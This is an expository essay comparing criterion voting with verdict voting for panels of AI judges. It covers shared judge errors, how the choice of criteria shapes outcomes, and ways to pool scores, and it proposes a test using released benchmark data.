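*Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) compares the two methods as ways of finding the truth. A shorter version of the paper, *Democracy and Argument*, uses the example of a university department that should give a candidate tenure only if the candidate's teaching and research are both good enough. The members judge independently, and each has the same chance of being right about either criterion.

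They found that criterion voting is usually more likely to reach the right verdict. Verdict voting does better in some cases where the committee is small, its members are not very reliable and few candidates meet the criteria. Its advantage comes from mistakes that happen to lead to the right verdict. Suppose a change works but is unsafe:

| | Works | Safe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | reject |
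| Judge 2 | no | yes | reject |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | accept |
| Majority | yes | yes | reject |

Verdict voting correctly rejects the change, but only because Judge 2, who is wrong about both criteria, votes to reject it. Criterion voting wrongly accepts it. A judge who is wrong about a criterion can still reach the right verdict, but only when the work fails at least one criterion. If the work meets every criterion, a judge who thinks it fails one will wrongly reject it.

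If the reasons must also be right, criterion voting always does at least as well as verdict voting. Whenever a majority of judges is right about both criteria, a majority is right about each one, but the majorities that are right about each criterion can consist of different judges. With three judges who are right about each criterion 80% of the time, criterion voting gets both criteria right 80.3% of the time, while a majority of judges is right about both only 70.5% of the time. When exactly one criterion holds, verdict voting gives the right verdict more often than criterion voting (93.1% against 90.7%), but in about a quarter of the cases where verdict voting is right, most of the judges don't have the right reasons.

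If the panel only decides whether to release a program, a correct rejection prevents the harm whatever the reason. But if the system sends the judges' explanations to a programmer, Judge 2's mistake could lead the programmer to repair a feature that already works and leave the security flaw in place. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a model to check whether a judge's explanation supports its verdict on a criterion. This check would catch a judge that describes a flaw and then reports that there is none, but it would miss Judge 2, whose false explanation does support its answers.

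Verdict voting also leaves the panel without a position on the criteria. Slavkovik says verdict voting may be enough in law but is unacceptable as a general way of combining judgments. Bovens and Rabinowicz explain that Pettit values premise-based voting in a democracy because it makes the reasons for a decision public, so citizens can challenge them. A developer whose program the panel rejects has a similar interest in knowing which criterion the program failed.

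On the other side, Bovens and Rabinowicz mention the view that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable method produced it. By that standard, verdict voting can be the better source of knowledge when it is right more often than voting on criteria.

### What counts as a criterion

Criterion voting has a further problem, which Bovens and Rabinowicz left open. The result can depend on how finely somebody divides the question. Suppose a change is acceptable only if it is tested and reversible. It counts as tested if it has passed an automatic test or a manual trial, and as reversible if there is a backup or an undo command. Three judges assess whether each of these is adequate:

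| | Automatic test | Manual trial | Backup | Undo command | Tested | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 3 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Majority | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The panel accepts the change if it votes on the verdict or on the criteria "tested" and "reversible", but rejects it if it votes on the four smaller questions, even though no judge has changed any opinion.

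Dividing a criterion into alternatives, as here, can only make criterion voting stricter. Dividing it into several requirements can only make the voting more lenient, because judges who reject the work for different reasons then spread their votes against it across different requirements. Whoever writes the list of criteria can therefore influence the result without influencing the judges. Verdict voting avoids this if the judges' verdicts stay the same, but a language model's verdict may well change when someone rewrites its instructions.

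There is no neutral way to choose how detailed the criteria should be. They must at least determine the verdict, or the panel may vote on all of them and still have no verdict. Beyond that, it makes sense to stop at questions that the judges can answer reliably and where a user could act on a "no". For example, a developer can act on "there is no adequate backup", but may not need a separate vote on every property of the backup.

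### Judges that share their mistakes

All the percentages above assume independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panel was right on 72.0% of the items in the main test, while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but the expected number for independent judges is less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Weighting the votes by the judges' accuracy, or using a standard statistical model of their errors, closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

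That test put only one question to the judges about each item, so it didn't compare the two ways of voting. But the calculation for two criteria shows how shared errors would affect them. If three judges who are each right 80% of the time all copy one judge's answers on half of the items, chosen at random, the panel accepts work that fails one criterion as follows:

| | Independent judges | Copying half the time |
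|---|---|---|
| Criterion voting | 9.3% | 12.7% |
| Verdict voting | 6.9% | 11.4% |

Copying makes both methods worse and narrows the difference between them. More independent judges would help keep out bad work here more than a better choice of voting method would.

AI judges also appear to share errors on individual criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper judging model called Jev. In a sample of 84 cases where Jev was confidently wrong, the median of three language models, judging one criterion at a time, matched Jev's wrong answer 82 times and the correct answer once. When the language models received all the criteria at once, the median matched Jev's answer in all 83 cases with complete results. Judging the criteria separately therefore removed almost none of these shared errors.

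Asking one judge repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) ran GPT-OSS-120B nine times on each criterion in a set of programming tasks. On 19.8% of the criteria, it was wrong in most of the runs. A single answer on those criteria was right 10.5% of the time, and a vote of five was right 4.4% of the time. (A vote of all nine was never right, but that follows from how the researchers selected the group.)

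*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying ambiguous criteria made AI judges agree more with each other but no more with people. A panel with clearer criteria may therefore contradict itself less often without giving better verdicts.

### Outvoting the judge who saw the conflict

Majority voting on a verdict can also discard a warning that only one judge gives. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave three models claims with written evidence and asked whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it, was insufficient or was conflicting. For example, the evidence on whether face masks cause hypoxia refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The data set labels this evidence conflicting, but the panel answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 96%.

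The panel chose a side on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. Xu had a readable vote from every judge for 27 of these. All three judges chose the same side on 14 of the 27, and on the other 13, two judges outvoted one who flagged the conflict. So almost half of these mistakes came from how the system combined the votes.

A rule that reports a conflict whenever any judge finds one reduced the number of mistakes from 28 to 15, but it lowered accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%. The rule would do more harm in ordinary use, because conflicting evidence is much rarer there than in Xu's sample. The development set that supplied many of the claims contains 38 with conflicting evidence and 427 with one-sided evidence. At the same error rates, the rule would prevent about three mistakes there and lose about 47 correct verdicts. It makes sense only if missing a conflict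 is far worse than reporting one that doesn't exist.

The verdict "conflicting" depends on two criteria, namely whether some of the evidence supports the claim and whether some refutes it. In a separate conversation, Xu asked newer models whether the evidence did both to a material extent. Two answered reliably enough for Xu to use their results. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. Each could quote evidence for both sides. On claims where they had correctly chosen a side, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively.

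This problem arises within the individual judge, before anyone combines votes. It suggests that a panel might detect more conflicts if it voted on the two criteria and software derived the verdict, but Xu didn't test that. When Xu had single judges list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict, three of the four newer models chose a side less often on conflicting claims. For the strongest of them, most of the gain came with a greater tendency to call one-sided evidence conflicting. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because Xu didn't complete a planned independent check of them.

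### Scores instead of votes

Many panels give scores, which then have to be pooled. In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), models interviewed simulated clients and wrote legal memos, which a panel of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored. *DLawBench* uses the median when all three judges give a score. For yes-or-no scores, the median is the majority vote, so it hides a dissent that the mean would reflect. If the scores are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67.

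The choice between median and mean also determines whether the order of pooling matters. For example, the three reviewers of the program change might score each criterion 0 or 1, with A giving 1 and 1, B giving 1 and 0, and C giving 0 and 1. The median is 1 on both criteria, so the overall score is 1. But each reviewer's own average across the criteria is 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the median of those is 0.5. Criterion voting and verdict voting differ in the same way. The mean is 0.67 either way, because the order of averaging makes no difference when every judge scores every criterion. However, an average lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another, so it can't enforce a rule that the work must meet both.

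Judges in *DLawBench* don't score models from their own company. When this leaves only two judges, the system uses the mean of their scores instead of the median of three, which could affect comparisons between models. Suppose each judge independently gives a memo credit for a certain point with probability 0.3. The expected score for that point is 0.3 with two judges but 0.22 with three. The difference would be smaller for judges that tend to agree.

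The mean is also more vulnerable to a judge that breaks down. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies failures such as an unreadable answer that software records as all zeros. The smallest of 13 judges failed this way on up to a third of one benchmark's multilingual prompts. If scores can fall outside the normal scale, a single faulty judge can move the mean by any amount. *ROPOLL* instead uses the geometric median, the set of scores with the smallest total distance from the judges' sets of scores. It withstands arbitrary failures as long as fewer than half of the judges are faulty. It also treats each judge's scores as a whole, whereas taking a separate median for each criterion ignores how a judge's scores relate to each other. The ordinary mean works better when the judges are imprecise but not faulty.

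### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare criterion voting with verdict voting on the same panel of AI judges, or to count how often such a panel's verdict contradicts its votes on the criteria. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (Lago, Castellana and Nemše, 2026) comes close. It describes a system in which each AI evaluator turns its findings into one overall vote before the system counts the votes. It notes that taking majorities on the separate findings first is generally a different method, but doesn't measure the difference.

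Existing data would allow a first test. Acharya and colleagues released about 28,000 sets of scores from 13 judges on three benchmarks, with a separate score for each attribute of an answer and reference scores to compare them with. Zhang and colleagues also released their data, which would help if it includes each judge's separate scores. The test could go like this:

1. Choose two or more attributes and a pass mark for each before looking at the results, and call an answer acceptable only if it passes on all of them.
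2. Apply this rule to each judge's scores to get that judge's verdict. Every judge is then consistent by construction.
3. Form panels of three. Thirteen judges allow 286 of them.
4. For each panel and answer, take a majority vote on the attributes and another on the verdicts, and count how often they conflict.
5. Apply the same rule to the reference scores, and compare how often each method accepts bad answers and rejects good ones.
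6. Compare the number of conflicts with what independent judges of the same accuracy would produce.

The data cover roughly 2,000 answers per judge, so even a conflict rate of 1% would give about 20 cases for a typical panel. Judges disagree most about answers close to the pass marks, so the rate will depend on where those are set. The researchers should therefore repeat the count with several different pass marks.

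This test would isolate the effect of combining the judges, but its verdicts would come from a formula. A model asked for an overall verdict may not follow its own answers on the criteria. The 2026 paper on screening warns of this, especially when a model writes its overall decision before its judgments on the criteria. A second test would ask each judge for its verdict and its answers on the criteria in separate conversations, and record which judges contradict themselves before counting contradictions in the panel. Literature screening would be a good setting because researchers already use written criteria, the decision is yes or no, and human reviewers have already decided which papers belong.
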